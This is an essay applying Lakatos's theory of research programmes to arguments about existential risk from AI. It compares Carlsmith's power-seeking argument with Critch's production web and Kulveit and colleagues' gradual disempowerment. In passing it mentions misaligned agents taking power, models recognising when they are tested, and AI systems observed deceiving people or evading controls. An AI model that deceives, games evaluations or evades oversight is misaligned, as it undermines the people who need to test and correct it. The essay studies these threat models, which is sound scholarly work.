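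The production web and gradual disempowerment form the kind of series Lakatos had in mind, because Kulveit and colleagues extended Critch's reasoning about companies to culture and the state. The extension has new implications, for example that governments would become less responsive to citizens as they automate their own work. In Lakatos's terms this is theoretical progress, though it still has little empirical confirmation.

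### Competition as part of the protective belt

Carlsmith relies partly on competition to explain why anyone would deploy an AI system that might turn on them. Competition is then an auxiliary assumption, like the extra planet, Neptune, that astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

Davidson takes a similar view, regarding gradual disempowerment as "a useful lens on the risks of power concentration and misalignment" rather than an important risk of its own kind. He also compares the version with half-aligned AI to Christiano's picture of a slow catastrophe. But because his lens also covers people who concentrate power, he does not treat the whole account as part of the argument about misaligned AI.

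This reading fits the end of the 2021 debate, when Critch agreed with Shah that his own stories needed poor alignment as well as poor coordination, and it explains why the same people can accept both sets of ideas. It also adds a prediction to the power-seeking argument. If competition is why people deploy unsafe systems, they should do so more often where rivals are close behind, which doesn't follow from instrumental convergence alone.

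One argument for counting two research programmes is that the reasons for expecting competition to push people out do not depend on the power-seeking argument. Critch's grounds for expecting companies to drop human oversight would be just as good if no AI system ever sought power, whereas Le Verrier had grounds to believe in an unseen planet only because he trusted Newton's laws.

However, an auxiliary assumption can be independent in this way and still be useful. Lakatos imagines astronomers testing a theory of gravity on a distant planetary system that only a radio telescope can detect, so they have to rely on a theory of radio-optics, which has nothing to do with gravity. A specialist in radio-optics would study the theory that these astronomers treat as background. In the same way, competition can be an auxiliary assumption for Carlsmith and part of the core for Critch. Its auxiliary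 role in Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't show that Critch lacks a programme of his own.

The strongest structural claim, that aligning every individual AI system would not be enough to prevent catastrophe, has no use in the protective belt either. It is compatible with Carlsmith's hard core, since misaligned agents might take power in one future and obedient ones might displace people in another. But it solves no problem for the power-seeking argument. It challenges the view that alignment should come first because solving it would remove most of the danger.

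### A shared problem and no programme

Geneticists, surgeons and epidemiologists study cancer with different theories, and nobody expects them to share a hard core or decide whether they belong to one research programme or several. Engineers, economists, philosophers and scholars of international relations all work on existential risk from AI, which could be the same kind of problem.

Some participants don't behave like defenders of a core, either. Carlsmith grants that his claim about faulty objectives could be false, and Davidson tried to build the best case against his own position. Much of the structural writing also consists of single scenarios. The flash war takes up a few paragraphs of a blog post, and Kasirzadeh leaves the size of her threshold to later work. According to Lakatos, Newton despised people such as Robert Hooke, who stumbled on a first naive model but lacked the tenacity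 and ability to develop it into a research programme.

This is probably the right description of the flash war and the perfect storm, but it fits the rest less well. Cancer researchers broadly agree on what a cure would be, whereas Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether a world run by aligned AI would be a success. Research on misaligned AI also has a recognisable plan. When a model passes a test, researchers ask whether it recognised the test, and design one that is harder to recognise. Such a plan can guide a field even if its members attach probabilities to their central claims.

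Lakatos's scheme can also accommodate a core that is not a claim about the world. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) applies the scheme to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and describes the core as a computational language for stating and testing theories. Critics object that tiny changes to a picture can fool such networks but not people. Doerig and colleagues answer that these failures show which mechanisms the next models need, and do not refute the approach.

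By this looser standard, there would again be two programmes, because Carlsmith describes AI in terms of agents, plans and goals, while Critch's adviser tkgilbert explains events by roles and market structure. But the standard may be too loose, since almost any field with a favourite modelling tool would meet it.

### A young programme grafted onto an older one

In a longer version of his paper, published in 1970, Lakatos described new programmes that scientists had grafted onto older ones that contradicted them. Copernicus's astronomy began as a graft onto Aristotle's physics, and Niels Bohr's model of the atom as a graft onto James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons could circle the nucleus without losing energy. In Maxwell's theory, a circling charge radiates energy, so the electron should quickly spiral inwards.

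Lakatos thought it was rational for Bohr to carry on with an inconsistent programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed scientists to put an inconsistency into "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" while they developed the programme, but thought they eventually had to resolve it, because giving up consistency means giving up truth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) resembles a graft of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues kept the older argument's concern with existential catastrophe, its expectation that AI will outperform people at nearly everything, and its word "alignment", but rejected the assumption that aligning each system would be enough to prevent catastrophe. The inconsistency is milder than Bohr's, because it concerns what people should work on, not the laws of nature. The earlier structural writing fits the description less well, because it is about as old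 as the best-known statement of the agent-centred argument.

Grafting often stretches a concept, and Prout's successors show when that is worthwhile. Chemists had assumed that they could separate any two pure elements by chemical means. Ernest Rutherford's school gave up this assumption and allowed for forms of an element that react identically but differ in weight, now called isotopes. Natural chlorine is about three-quarters one isotope, with a weight near 35, and one-quarter another, with a weight near 37, so its average weight is

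0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5

The figure Stas had taken as a refutation was an average. The stretched concept also implied that chemists should separate elements by physical methods.

Kulveit and colleagues stretched "alignment" to cover economies, cultures and states. This broader usage would prove useful if it led to a reliable measure of whether a society was drifting away from what its people want. The Gradual Disempowerment Index is an attempt at such a measure.

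Work on the production web and gradual disempowerment is best described as a young research programme that has grown partly on an older one. It has its own core and the beginnings of a plan of work, but it still shares many of its authors with research on misaligned agents and takes much of its vocabulary from there. Lakatos expected a grafted programme to coexist peacefully with its host until it grew strong enough to compete. These two programmes seem most likely to come into conflict over what to do with well-aligned AI.

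The history of chlorine is also a reason to support both kinds of work. Prout's defenders never found the answer themselves, and Lakatos describes it as a side-result of progress in a distant programme.

### Whether a theory of physics suits forecasts

Lakatos took most of his examples from physics and chemistry, where researchers can repeat an observation. An existential catastrophe would happen once, and it would leave either nobody to revise the theory or nobody with the power to act on it.

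Fields outside philosophy have also used Lakatos's scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counted 33 papers citing him in the first 25 days of 2015. At most ten were straight philosophy, and the rest covered subjects such as international relations, education and political economy. This shows that the scheme is convenient, but not that people apply it well. Doerig and colleagues say their case holds even for readers who reject Lakatos, because all theories have guiding principles that are relatively isolated from direct tests. The comparison between Carlsmith and Critch can rely on the same modest assumption.

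Time is a more serious problem. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838. Lakatos approved of such patience, but a government deciding whether to regulate AI cannot wait three centuries. Feyerabend's complaint that Lakatos's scheme always allows people to ask "why not wait a bit longer?" has more force here than in astronomy.

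Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, adds a third category to progressive and degenerating programmes. A programme is stagnant when its theorists are still productive but outside obstacles keep evidence from arriving, as in parts of fundamental physics, so nobody can tell whether it is promising or failing. Research on power-seeking has largely left this state, since experimenters can now observe AI systems that deceive people or evade controls. The structural accounts are closer to it, because nobody can observe an economy that no longer needs people until one exists. But Branahl means the category to apply only where evaluation is impossible, and signs such as workers' share of income are already available, so supporters can't use stagnation as an excuse to ignore the evidence.

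Forecasts about people also differ from Edmond Halley's prediction that a comet would return, because a warning can change what people do. If governments took Duvenaud's warnings seriously and kept people in important jobs, gradual disempowerment might never happen, and the theory would look wrong even if it were sound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way round this. It says Lakatos probably shared Popper's view that nobody can predict the broad course of history, so a theory of capitalism could at best make conditional predictions. Its example is the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality is likely to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to act. The accounts of AI catastrophe make most sense as conditional predictions too. Researchers can test these by comparing places where rivalry is intense with places where it is not,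 though they can't test a date for human extinction.

A forecaster who predicts catastrophe "unless people act" could explain away every failed forecast, as Lakatos accused Marxists of doing, because somebody will always have done something. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance which actions would be enough to prevent the catastrophe and which, like a single company's eleven-day pause, would not.
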